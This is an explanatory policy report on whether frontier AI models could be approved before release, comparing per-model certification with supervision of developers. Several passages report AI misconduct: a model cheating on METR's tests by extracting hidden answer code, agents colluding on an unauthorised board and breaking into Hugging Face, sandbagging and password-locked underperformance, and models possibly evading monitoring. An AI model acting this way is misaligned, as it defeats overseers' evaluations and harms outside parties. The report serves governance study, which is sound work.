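# Frontier AI release schedules and whether each model could be approved before release

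## What it means to approve an AI model before release

Pre-approval of AI models is a proposed rule under which a developer may not release a new model until a public authority approves it. The proposals concern frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time, such as the ones behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Governments already require approval for aircraft, medicines and nuclear reactors, and *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) uses all three as precedents for AI. Under "approval regulation", as the paper describes it, a company must show through testing and analysis that its product is safe before putting it on the market.

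The pace of releases makes pre-release approval hard to apply. Developers release frontier models every few weeks, while drug reviews take months and outside testers whose access is documented have often had about a week. Whether approval could work at that speed depends on what exactly the authority approves, when it decides, and what power it has to enforce its decision.

### One model's path to the public

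OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in the summer of 2026, is a convenient example because the company, outside testers and the press documented most of the stages.

A frontier AI model consists mainly of its weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company's published account of its safety work on the model, lists the training data as public internet data, data from partner companies, and information from users, trainers and researchers. Further rounds of training, called post-training, then turn a text predictor into a usable product. At this stage, OpenAI uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to train it to reason at length before it answers. Developers also use post-training to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests.

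During training, the developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints. The checkpoint that an outsider tests may differ from the one that customers later use. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* reports that the biosecurity group SecureBio examined two pre-release checkpoints of GPT-5.5, Sol's predecessor, between 2 and 9 April 2026. An authority could in principle step in this early. Mark and Scher consider gates at three points: training itself, the publication of weights for anyone to download, and access through an API (the interface that lets other companies' software use a model).

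Next, the developer's own staff start to use the model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) treats this internal deployment as a separate stage between research and external deployment. The distinction matters because a model can cause harm without being released. In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI then paused some training for two weeks, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) records that it also made an alignment evaluation (a test of whether the model keeps to its instructions and limits) a condition of internal use for its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra. An authority whose power begins at release has no say over how a developer trains, tests or uses a model before then.

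OpenAI added safeguards to Sol before giving outsiders access. It trained the model to refuse some requests, and added classifiers that check answers as the model writes them, reviews of suspicious accounts, and limits on who may use the most sensitive functions. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports more than 700,000 hours of processor time on automated attacks against these defences, equivalent to running a single chip for about eighty years. An approval would therefore have to cover both the weights and the safeguards, and a developer can change the safeguards outside the model without changing the weights.

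OpenAI opened a limited preview on 26 June. At the US government's request, it admitted only a small group of partners, around 20 organisations according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The preview was already a release if that means making a model available to anyone outside the developer, whether selected partners or the public. The system card for the wider launch is dated 9 July, thirteen days after the preview opened.

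A hold is how long a review delays a release that is otherwise ready. An outsider cannot say with any confidence how many of those thirteen days were a hold. OpenAI clearly thought the restriction kept the model from people who should have had it. But it also used the preview to find out whether its safeguards were blocking legitimate work, and it kept testing throughout, so it may have needed some of that time anyway.

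Developers also keep changing a model after release. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI describes itself as "continually iterating" and warns that its scores for older models come from recent versions and may not match the figures it published at launch. When an update is large enough, the developer gives it a new number. A point release is an updated version of an existing model, usually marked by a change after the decimal point. GPT-5.6 looks like a point release because it follows GPT-5.5, but OpenAI announced it as a "next-generation model". Under the naming system introduced with it, Sol and the two smaller models, Terra and Luna, can each advance on a separate schedule.

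A model's documentation can also change after release. OpenAI logged six changes to Astra's system card in the 26 days after releasing the model. One corrected health-test scores that a misconfigured evaluation had distorted, another added two more models in an appendix, and a third covered a new line of always-on agents running on Astra. An authority that had approved Astra on 3 September would have had to decide which of these changes warranted another review.

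### Four powers

People who speak of the government "approving" an AI model may have any of four quite different powers in mind.

Notice is the mildest form of pre-release oversight. The authority learns that a model is coming, or what the developer has found out about it, but can do nothing further. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) roughly fits this category because it is a disclosure law. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) examines how the state is putting it into practice. OpenAI gave the US government fuller notice when it showed officials its plans for GPT-5.6 and the models' capabilities before the launch.

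The power of testing lets the authority, or someone it trusts, use the model. The testing window is how long an outside tester can use the model before release; SecureBio had eight days with GPT-5.5. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, sets up a voluntary version in which developers offer the government up to 30 days with a "covered frontier model", the news site teiss reported. Testing a model before release does not give anyone the power to stop the release. The evaluation organisation METR tested Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information (METR, 2026). METR made no change to its conclusions at OpenAI's request, but it still told readers not to treat the exercise as "robust formal oversight".

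An authority can also advise delay by asking the developer to wait or to release to fewer people, which the developer is legally free to decline. For example, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the GPT-5.6 preview. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. Officials then approved access customer by customer, according to a Bloomberg report cited by The Next Web (2026).

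The timing may help explain why a request gave the government so much control. When the request became public, two models from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, were offline because of a binding order from the Commerce Department, so OpenAI could see what the government could do to a company in its position. Advice from a body with other powers can have much the same effect as a refusal. Axios' source, however, attributed the request to the model's capability and denied that the administration was becoming more heavy-handed.

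A system counts as pre-approval only if an authority can refuse permission and releasing a model without that permission is unlawful. The export controls imposed on Anthropic had legal force, but they were not pre-approval because they came after release. They barred foreign nationals from using two models, and because Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, it switched both off for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, ending a two-week standoff and leaving the company and the administration in what Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, described as a fragile truce. Recall and pre-approval differ most when the authority is idle or overworked, because its inaction leaves a model on the market under a recall power but keeps it off under pre-approval, where each day of delay harms the developer.

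### The product or the firm

Each of these powers can apply to a model or to the company that makes it. A drug regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration judges one medicine at a time, and the maker may not sell it until the agency approves it. A bank supervisor licenses the bank, sets rules for its capital and inspects how it manages risk, but does not approve each loan.

Pre-approval resembles drug regulation, with a regulator approving each model before release. The alternative, entity-based regulation, resembles bank supervision. It applies rules to the developer's security, testing practice and internal decisions, and the developer can then release models without seeking approval for each one. The choice affects pace because the regulator's workload grows with the number of models under pre-approval, but with the much smaller number of developers under entity-based regulation.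 Tiered review is a compromise that still regulates individual models but requires a full review only for large changes, with a shorter review or simple notification for small ones.

### Who tests models now

Four bodies come up again and again in the record of pre-release testing, two of them public and two private. None can refuse permission.

The American public body has had three names. It began as the AI Safety Institute under a 2023 executive order. Two years later, the Trump administration turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* described as "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence"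 with "Super Intelligence". TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* described this as a change in wording, not technology. This report uses CAISI because most of the documents use that name.

CAISI, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), evaluates AI models under voluntary agreements with developers. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, while its earlier partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic were updated and continued, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed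 so that testers can see what the underlying model can do. The centre concentrates on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Its duties in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* also include acting as the industry's main point of contact in government and guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. CAISI would need a rather different mandate before it could credibly reject a model.

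Its British counterpart is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The contents page of the GPT-5.6 card lists three pieces of work by the institute, on the model's alignment, how well observers can monitor its reasoning, and the strength of its safeguards. UK AISI depends on developers' goodwill for access to their models. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that the institute would not get access to the two companies' new models. For Anthropic, this was the second such refusal within a month.

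METR is an American nonprofit best known for measuring how long a task an AI system can finish unaided. Apollo Research, a private group that began in London, looks for deception in AI systems. It tested GPT-5.6 for sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance in an evaluation. Sandbagging is a problem for any approval system because it would make the test results used to decide approval unreliable.

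### Bottleneck, rubber stamp or workable review

Per-model approval could turn out in three ways, and each needs a criterion that evidence could meet or fail.

Approval is a bottleneck if it holds up releases that are otherwise ready, or if models arrive faster than the authority can review them and a queue builds. A review can run while the developer is still preparing the release, so the delay may be shorter than the review. If a 30-day review begins 20 days before the developer is ready, it delays the release by ten days; if it begins 30 days before, it causes no delay. Time spent fixing a serious fault that reviewers find should not count as delay, since the model was not ready. A delay of a day or two would hardly be a bottleneck, but one of several weeks would be if the next model is only weeks away. Mark and Scher consider approval regulation sound policy but concede that administrative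 procedure may be too slow for AI.

Approval is a rubber stamp if it comes on time but could not have found a serious fault, such as a universal method of defeating the safeguards or a tendency to act outside the limits users set. A count of approvals and refusals cannot show whether approval is a rubber stamp, because an authority that has never refused a model may have seen only sound ones. A better test is whether reviewers, with the access and testing time they had, could have caught a fault that was discovered later or planted as a check.

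METR's work on Sol shows how hard that can be, even with good access. METR had the final checkpoint, a version without guardrails, and the model's raw reasoning. It tried to estimate the length of task, in human working time, that Sol completes half the time. But Sol cheated on the tests more often than any public model METR had run on the same setup, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and METR considered neither figure robust. METR relied partly on scores that OpenAI had supplied to conclude that Sol was not far beyond other models.

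This does not prove that such testing is a rubber stamp. METR did find cheating and concealment by the model, partly through incidents that OpenAI disclosed, and an authority with legal powers could demand more than METR was able to ask for. But METR also raised a problem that a longer testing window would not solve. If later models misbehave less in tests, they may have improved, or they may have learned to evade the monitoring. METR considers it impossible to tell which from a traditional pre-release evaluation without deep access to the developer's internal systems.

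Review is workable if it has a real chance of finding a serious fault while there is still time to act, and if the hold is short compared with the gap between releases. It does not need to catch every fault, just as drug regulators do not catch every fault. Thorough review and a short hold are in tension, because the most obvious way to find more faults is to test for longer.

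## The case for approving each model

Supporters of a veto over releases would accept a longer hold to get a more thorough review, because they think some of the damage a dangerous model might do after release would be irreversible. Mark and Scher point out that governments tend to act after a disaster. The US created the Federal Aviation Administration after a mid-air collision over the Grand Canyon in 1956, and Congress tightened financial regulation only after unemployment in the Great Recession had peaked. They argue that waiting for a disaster may be too late with an AI system more capable than people.

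*Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) starts from a drug disaster in 1937. An American company sold a new liquid medicine for strep throat after checking only its flavour, appearance and smell. The medicine contained a poison used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died before the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had retrieved it all. The next year Congress made companies submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug.

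The comparison fits some forms of release better than others. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot recall the copies, and anyone with a copy can try to train the safeguards away. A developer that offers a model only through an API can switch it off, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, but this does not undo what users have already done with it. If the weights are stolen, the developer cannot switch off the stolen copy. Salvador notes that the weights amount to a single file, and that a thief who copies it in effect gets the trained model without paying for the training. Belfield (2024) reported in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that no company then met the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, which is meant to stop criminal gangs and insiders.

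Developers also compete to be first, and Salvador thinks this rewards them for cutting tests short. Developers and their users get most of the gains from a successful release, while the whole population shares the risk. As an example of rushed testing, Salvador cites a 2024 Washington Post report that OpenAI pressed its safety staff to hurry their tests to meet a launch date. One episode is weak evidence about a whole industry. OpenAI's pause in training in 2026 is some evidence against the claim, though it came only after the Hugging Face break-in.

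Without a veto over a model's release, outside testers see only what the developer agrees to show them. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Carpenter and Ezell argue that a regulator probably sets a higher bar for releasing a product than the company does, so the company tests more than it otherwise would. In *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (AI Now Institute, 2024), Lenhart and Myers West trace the FDA's influence to this control over entry to the market, which they say gives the agency "a big stick" (quoted in Salvador).

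Rapid releases may strengthen the regulator's leverage. A drug company depends on a stream of new approvals, so it has good reason to keep the regulator's trust. Salvador argues that a frontier developer has at least as much reason, because rivals overtake its best model within a year. A developer that lost the regulator's trust could fall behind while waiting for its next approval.

The last argument for approving each model is accountability. When officials approved GPT-5.6 customer by customer, they relied on a request. A statute would specify what a developer has to show, and the developer could challenge a refusal. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, says that private assurers can never substitute for the authority it wants federal law to provide. But public regulators can also depend on industry. Company fees supply slightly more than half of the FDA's $4.6 billion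 budget for medical product safety. Salvador suggests a similar arrangement for AI but warns that it could leave the regulator too close to the companies that fund it.

### How certification would work

Salvador's proposal adapts the FAA's process for certifying new types of aircraft. A hypothetical Federal AI Administration would oversee a model from the first plans until after its release, and the developer would need the agency's agreement to move from each stage to the next.

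While still planning a model, the developer tells the regulator how much computing power it expects to use in training. The full process applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. Salvador took this threshold from the 2023 executive order on AI, and no model had crossed it at the time. The regulator could also bring a model into the process if it was slightly below the threshold or had an unusual design.

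The developer then applies for permission to train. A board of officials, inspectors and independent experts examines the model's design and training data, the timetable, the planned safety measures and the security of the data centres. The developer must also predict how well the model will perform at successive checkpoints. It can base these forecasts partly on scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the computing power and data used in training. The developer has good reason to be accurate, because a forecast that is too high commits it to expensive security it does not need, and one that is too low may lead the regulator to interrupt training.

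During training, the developer tests each checkpoint against its forecast. If the results fall outside the agreed range, the developer must revise its predictions and may have to tighten security. The board could halt training if, for instance, a model matched the world's best model a third of the way through and looked likely to improve much further.

Meanwhile, the regulator and the developer agree on what must be shown about the finished model. The regulator leads on the list of requirements, which Salvador calls the certification basis, and the developer plans an experiment for each one. In aviation, such a list can be highly specific. A two-engine airliner must be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2 percent from 400 feet above the runway, and its emergency lights must work for ten minutes after an emergency landing. Unusual designs must meet extra conditions, and the Airbus A380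 had 32 of them. An AI model might have to stay below a set rate of harmful answers on a test of bias. A model that can browse the web on its own might have to obey the files that list which pages of a website automated visitors should not access.

Once training ends, the developer runs the experiments and submits results as they come in, so the regulator can start checking early. The regulator has full access to the model and repeats a sample of the experiments, preferably without telling the developer which ones. If the model fails a requirement, the developer can offer more evidence, change the model or ask for a narrower release. Changing the model means repeating a large share of the tests. A successful application ends with a deployment card that lists the permitted uses, and any other use is illegal.

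After release, the regulator and the developer retest the model periodically, the developer reports incidents, and inspectors visit. The regulator can suspend or revoke the certificate. A developer that wants to retrain a released model to fix a safety problem has to notify the regulator, but can normally keep the model available while they repeat some of the tests.

### Training, weights and API access

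Salvador keeps Mark and Scher's gate before training but combines their other two, for weights and API access, into one deployment decision. The requirements for deployment depend on who will be able to use the model and how.

The training gate is there because a dangerous model is worth stealing as soon as its weights exist, even if the developer never releases it. At deployment, the regulator would have to test a model in the ways its future users could use it. Anyone who downloads the weights can retrain the model, so the tests for an open release should include retraining it. API users can do less unless the developer lets them retrain the model too. But Salvador cites researchers who extracted part of the weights of commercial models through public APIs, so the regulator would have to consider theft there as well.

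The rules would also cover internal deployment, where they would be hard to enforce. A developer could finish a supervised training run, secretly copy the model and let its own engineers use the copy. Salvador's main safeguard against this is legal protection for employees who report it.

Belfield would introduce approval before release more gradually. Companies would first have to tell the government about their planned training runs, security, large data centres and safety test results. These duties could become stricter as models became more capable. Companies could then need permission to train a model, rather than only having to give notice, and the regulator could use the test results to decide whether they may deploy it. A refusal would not have to be final, because the regulator could ask for more tests, stronger safeguards or further training on different data.

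### Whether the tests would be good enough

A certification process is limited by the quality of its tests. Salvador places five obstacles to certification in the most serious group: secret or substituted deployments, writing a complete list of requirements, showing that a model meets them, keeping the computing threshold up to date, and the effect of regulatory delay on America's lead.

Salvador considers the list of requirements perhaps the most threatening of these. Aviation regulators can draw on decades of accident data, and the FAA can cap the expected number of casualties for commercial space launches at 0.0001. Nobody has comparable data for AI. Carpenter and Ezell give this as one reason to doubt that approval, "simplistically applied", suits frontier AI. Carpenter (2024) also lists the difficulty of defining the product and Knightian uncertainty, the economists' term for cases where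 nobody can put a probability on the harm.

A regulator also has to know that the model it tests is the model people will use. Volkswagen fitted 11 million vehicles with devices that cut emissions only in laboratory tests. Researchers have similarly built an AI model that performs below its real ability unless it receives a password. Even aviation regulators can miss deception. Salvador cites the FAA's record of two deaths in American commercial aviation since 2010, but describes how Boeing won an exemption from one requirement for the 737 MAX and hid what it knew about unsafe systems.

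These weaknesses make it harder to claim that an approved model is safe. For some risks, approval might mean only that a model passed the best tests available. But the weaknesses are not by themselves a reason to prefer voluntary testing, which relies on much the same experiments and gives testers less power to demand information.

### Who has supported a veto

In 2023 several prominent people asked for something close to pre-approval. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the US Senate that his company supported risk assessments before deployment as part of a licensing system. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, also called for licensing, with security guarantees before deployment. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework that would make licences depend on risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting. A licence can apply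 to the developer instead of each model, so people who support licensing do not always support approving each model.

The main requirement of a more recent American framework is an evaluation by CAISI before release, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). CAISI could not block the model, and if it missed its deadline the developer could release anyway, whereas under a veto the developer would have to wait for approval. The Institute objects that such a requirement is only as effective as CAISI's capacity allows, so the agency would need enough staff and tools to keep pace with every frontier release.

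Americans for Responsible Innovation supports federal oversight but says that compliance should not by itself protect a developer from liability. It would let federal law displace state law only within the specific area that Congress chose to regulate, such as testing or certification for catastrophic risk.

An American veto would also face a constitutional challenge. The First Amendment protects speech, and courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, in which the government blocks speech before publication. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of State*, Bernstein challenged a rule requiring a licence to export his encryption program, and a district court agreed that software could be speech. Mark and Scher read the later appeal as excluding code that only a machine reads, though the case set no binding precedent. They conclude that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms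 but not its weights. Even if a court disagreed, they expect it to treat approval as an administrative prior restraint, which is lawful with the right procedural safeguards. A ban on publishing AI research would face a much harder test, because the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. They also think Congress would have to pass a new law, and that whether it survived would depend on how specific the rules were. Salvador suggests that the first certification lists may have to rely on broad principles because regulators understand the models so poorly, which could make such a law harder to defend.

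### If the evidence takes longer than the release cycle

Both detailed proposals assumed a much slower industry. Salvador expected a new generation of models every one to two years, and Belfield thought a few companies would each do one or two frontier training runs a year. A regulator that started work during the planning stage would then have many months to prepare. Point releases every few weeks do not fit that timetable. Salvador counts the computing power used in later training as well as the original run, so an updated version of a large model would normally be over the threshold too. Salvador accepts that small changes to existing models might not need a board, but does not say how small.

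The most direct reply to this objection is that releases should slow down. If it takes longer to gather evidence of safety than to produce the next model, the developer is releasing models before anyone has that evidence. The release date is a business decision that the developer can change. The developer could also combine several small updates into one larger release and submit that for approval. Salvador comes close to this view in warning that a faster but less reliable process is not always worth having.

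Drug law offers a precedent. Under a 1938 law, the FDA had only 60 days to reject an unsafe drug. After thalidomide caused birth defects, mostly abroad, Congress extended the limit to 180 days and required clinical trials, and drug companies had to adjust.

The reply works only where more time would produce better evidence. A laboratory study of whether a model helps beginners handle a dangerous virus can't be rushed, so waiting for the results has an obvious benefit. But if a model can recognise that it is being tested, another month of the same tests may reveal nothing new. Slower releases would also reduce safety in some ways. Each new model would differ more from the last, so users and outside researchers would have fewer chances to find problems while they were still small. And unless the regulator could police internal deployment, developers would keep using newer models that nobody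 outside had seen.

### Foreign rivals and early access for defenders

A national veto delays only the companies it covers. Salvador accepts that the tolerable delay may be quite short in an industry where no lead lasts more than a year.

The damage a delay does depends on when it occurs. If a regulator holds every finished model for 60 days while the developer works on the next one, each model is released 60 days late, but the time between releases does not change. If the regulator instead takes 60 days to authorise each training run, and the developer has to sit idle, the delays accumulate, and after four generations the developer is eight months behind. Requiring approval before training therefore threatens a national lead more than requiring it before release, although it is also the option that protects weights from theft. Mark and Scher argue that approval can help a country compete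 by keeping valuable technology from its rivals.

Belfield would try to bring rivals under similar rules. An international agency, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear facilities, would certify each country's regulation of frontier AI, and countries without certified rules could not import the most advanced AI chips. This is more plausible because only one to three companies carry out many of the steps in the chip supply chain. But Belfield expects the institutions to take years or decades to build, and the plan would be much less effective if developers could manage with fewer advanced chips. Salvador cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. A country cut off from the best chips could therefore reach today's capabilities later, even if it could not keep up with the frontier.

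A hold can also keep tools from people who would use them for protection. A model that is good at finding flaws in software can help an attacker break in or help the owner fix the flaw first. A delay protects the owner if attackers have nothing comparable, but it mainly hurts defenders if attackers already have a stolen model or a similar one from abroad. A regulator would have to judge which was the case, probably with poor information about what attackers had.

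Approval in stages would lessen this drawback. Under Salvador's plan, a regulator could certify a model for a small group of security teams while it continued to review the public release. OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6 followed roughly that pattern. Choosing who gets early access is difficult. Large technology companies and government agencies are easy to vet, but much of the software they depend on comes from small groups of volunteers who are unlikely to be included at first.

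## The case for supervising the developer instead

The proposals for a veto would regulate the model. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that the law should instead single out the companies that build the most powerful models and oversee their activities as a whole. They count five to ten such companies in the United States. They do not object to every rule about models, and they leave open how strict the oversight should be.

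Regulators supervise banks but approve individual drugs partly because banks change their products often, while drug development is slow and changes little from year to year. A failure inside a bank can also make a safe product risky overnight, whereas a drug maker's actions normally can't make a drug more dangerous after it ships. Ball and Ramakrishnan think a widely used AI model is more like the bank's product. Attackers keep finding ways around its safeguards, or hide instructions in web pages to trick an AI agent that reads them. The developer has to keep responding, because a model that was safe when it was approved may not be safe a month later.

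### When a model counts as new

A regulator that approves models needs a rule for when a changed model counts as new and must be submitted. Ball (2025) says in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that developers adjust the weights of existing models almost weekly. They announce some of these updates as features, while others are closer to bug fixes. Developers can also build a more capable system without starting from scratch, by fine-tuning a model (training it a little further for some purpose), combining several models, or adding scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks.

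Ball and Ramakrishnan see no good way to decide when a changed model counts as a new one. If every small change makes a new model, the developer would have to file for approval constantly. A looser rule would have to specify which changes matter, and nobody is sure which technical features produce serious risks. Researchers are also working on models that keep learning while people use them, which would leave no finished version to approve.

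Some risks do not come from any single model. A developer can run hundreds of small models in parallel, each doing part of a task, and the group may be more dangerous than any member of it. In another of Ball and Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer has a highly capable agent that knows nothing secret about biological weapons, and a much weaker model that does. A regulator might reasonably approve both, but the danger comes from connecting them, which the developer could do without releasing anything. Other risks have little to do with models, such as a foreign government stealing a training method or managers quietly abolishing an internal safety check.

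This is a strong argument against relying only on model approval, but a weaker one against requiring approval at all. A major release such as GPT-6 Astra is easy to recognise as a new model, even if borderline cases are hard to classify.

### What compute thresholds missed

A law that covers only some models also needs a way to select them, and legislators have mostly used the amount of computation in training. California's SB 1047 would have covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and an amendment added a minimum computing cost of $100 million. The governor vetoed the bill in September 2024. The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations poses systemic risk (Caputo, 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*).

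These thresholds made sense while developers improved models mainly by enlarging pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Pretraining took up about 99 percent of the computing power used in training, and scaling laws roughly predicted how capable the model would be.

Soon after the veto, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason before answering. It was significantly better than other frontier models, especially at mathematics and coding, and it improved further with more time to think. The same weights could therefore perform quite differently depending on how much computing power was used to run them, and a training threshold does not count that computing power. People disagree about whether SB 1047 would have covered o1. It almost certainly would not have covered o1-mini, a far smaller version that could still beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding.

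A regulator could try to keep up by counting more kinds of computation toward its threshold, but it would then have to decide whether to include the computation used to generate artificial training data, or the computation lost when a training run fails and restarts. Ball and Ramakrishnan's hardest case is a model that helps invent a more efficient design for its successor, which might then fall below the threshold because the earlier model was so capable.

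Thresholds can also cover too many models. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that the most powerful models of the next few years will probably exceed any threshold set today, so the law is less likely to miss them. But many ordinary models will eventually exceed it too, and a small agency would waste time on them. A law could instead cover any model that shows a dangerous ability, but that would give developers a reason not to test for one.

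### Which firms, and what a supervisor would examine

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample clause covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on research and development aimed at general-purpose AI models in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. The figure is an illustration, and legislators could choose another sum, count only spending on computing, or combine a spending test with a compute threshold. The leading firms and their budgets probably change more slowly than the models do, so legislators would have to revise any of these tests less often than one based on the models themselves.

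A developer might try to escape supervision by splitting its research among several companies. Courts and regulators already disregard such arrangements in banking, bankruptcy and employment law, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think the split would be obvious because there are so few frontier firms.

A supervisor would examine how a covered developer trains and tests its models, uses them internally, protects its research secrets, and watches for sabotage by its staff. The developer might have to report at regular intervals on any major new capability or dangerous tendency it had found in the models it was training, storing or offering, and on the tests it had used to look for them. Between these reports, it would disclose any major decision likely to produce a large gain in capability or a serious risk, whether the developer called the result a new model, an update or a new system.

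Much stricter laws could require developers to appoint a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or to bring in independent auditors before risky decisions. The strictest could have inspectors oversee AI laboratories as closely as nuclear plants, with operating licences and security clearances for staff. Ball and Ramakrishnan say only that meaningful transparency rules of some kind seem prudent.

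Proponents of firm-level rules also think they suit a period when nobody agrees on what a dangerous model looks like. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) criticises the executive order of June 2026 as a licensing regime in all but name, and says that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to get a licence. A supervisor can start collecting evidence before such a standard exists, whereas an authority that approves models needs one to give reasons for its decisions.

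### The break-in at Hugging Face

Approval at release also comes late, because dangerous abilities and tendencies are likely to appear during training, before the developer asks permission to sell the model.

AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, between 11 and 13 July 2026, during one of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. METR investigated independently and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to understand how the test's scoring system worked.

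The harm came from OpenAI's own testing and involved no release. Requiring approval before release would not have covered the test, and might have led to more like it, because an authority that wanted to know whether a model could break into computers would ask for such tests. The approval Salvador would require before training might have helped if the board had examined the security of the test environment as well as that of the data centres. But a board that did so would be supervising the developer's practices, which is what Ball and Ramakrishnan propose.

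A supervisor with the power to interview staff and inspect the test environment might have found warning signs. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before the attack. In company emails, executives called for faster testing, which went ahead without appropriate security checks. But an inspector who visited once a year might have missed a test that the company set up between visits.

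### The duties developers have now

California's SB 53, which regulates developers at the firm level, was already in force when the agents attacked. It took effect on 1 January 2026, with some duties for every frontier developer and heavier ones for those with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the law firm ZwillGen. A large developer must write, publish and comply with a safety framework, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill. The developer decides much of what the framework contains and is then legally bound by it. DLA Piper (2025) notes that the framework must cover internal governance and catastrophic risk from the company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer must review the framework at least once a year.

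The break-in is awkward for supporters of firm-level rules because SB 53, on paper, dealt with much the same kind of failure. But SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law, and its framework duty covers only catastrophic risk. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a risk counts as catastrophic only if one incident could kill or seriously injure over 50 people, or cause property damage above $1 billion. A break-in at one software company would have to be extraordinarily costly to qualify. The plaintiffs in a class action over the attack allege that OpenAI broke a computer fraud law, and argue that the agents' autonomy is no defence.

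SB 53 also keeps the model as a unit of regulation. Every frontier developer has to publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one, though the state does not have to approve the report. California therefore still has to decide what counts as a new model, but a mistake matters less than it would under pre-approval. A developer that wrongly treats an update as minor has failed to publish a report, whereas under pre-approval it would have an unlawful product on the market.

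The act also sets up incident reporting and extends whistleblower protections, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The act leaves out several of SB 1047's stricter requirements, including safety procedures before training, the ability to shut a model down completely, and annual third-party audits.

Ziosi and colleagues call California's approach "trust but verify". Companies design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence for them, and public bodies get some means of checking the claims. The state still has to build its capacity to evaluate models and ensure it hears enough about serious incidents. New York and Illinois have since taken similar approaches. New York's RAISE Act requires developers to register from November 2026 and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to WXXI News's *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* and Mondaq's *New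 York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual audits, which, unlike publication alone, can test whether a company does what its framework says.

These state laws bind the companies they cover, but the federal arrangement is voluntary. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The text quoted in The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* sets out four layers of control. Each company monitors its models during training and deployment, partly to make sure they do not hack into other systems. An internal team checks that these controls work, and an external auditor assesses them independently. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

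Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no one announced a means of enforcing it. According to its text, it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomed the accord as a positive step in many ways but noted that it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

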